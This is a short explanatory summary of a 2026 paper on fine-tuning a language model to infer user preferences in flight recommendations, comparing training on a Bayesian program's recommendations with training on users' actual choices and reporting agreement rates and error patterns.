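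*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a language model to recommend flights. The model sees which of three flights a user preferred in earlier rounds and has to infer whether the user cares about price, duration, number of stops or departure time. One copy of the model learned from the recommendations of a Bayesian program and another from the flights that users actually preferred. The copy that learned from the program agreed with it 84 percent of the time and the other copy 69 percent, while the original model was close to the 33 percent expected by chance.

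With unlimited training, the two copies should end up nearly the same. Under log loss, the best forecast of what a user will choose is the Bayesian probability of each choice, and the Bayesian program usually recommends the most probable choice. The difference between 84 and 69 percent therefore looks like underfitting. The second copy probably needed many more examples, because a single user's choice is a noisy clue to those probabilities, whereas the program's recommendation already reflects all the evidence.

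Even when the first copy disagreed with the program, its errors were more sensible than the second copy's. It gave an average probability of 52 percent to the program's second choice and 17 percent to its last choice, while the second copy gave them 48 and 26 percent. Tsvilodub and colleagues also transferred the first copy's internal beliefs about the user into the second. The second copy's recommendations improved but still didn't match the first copy's, so it had apparently learned less about both the user and how to use those beliefs.
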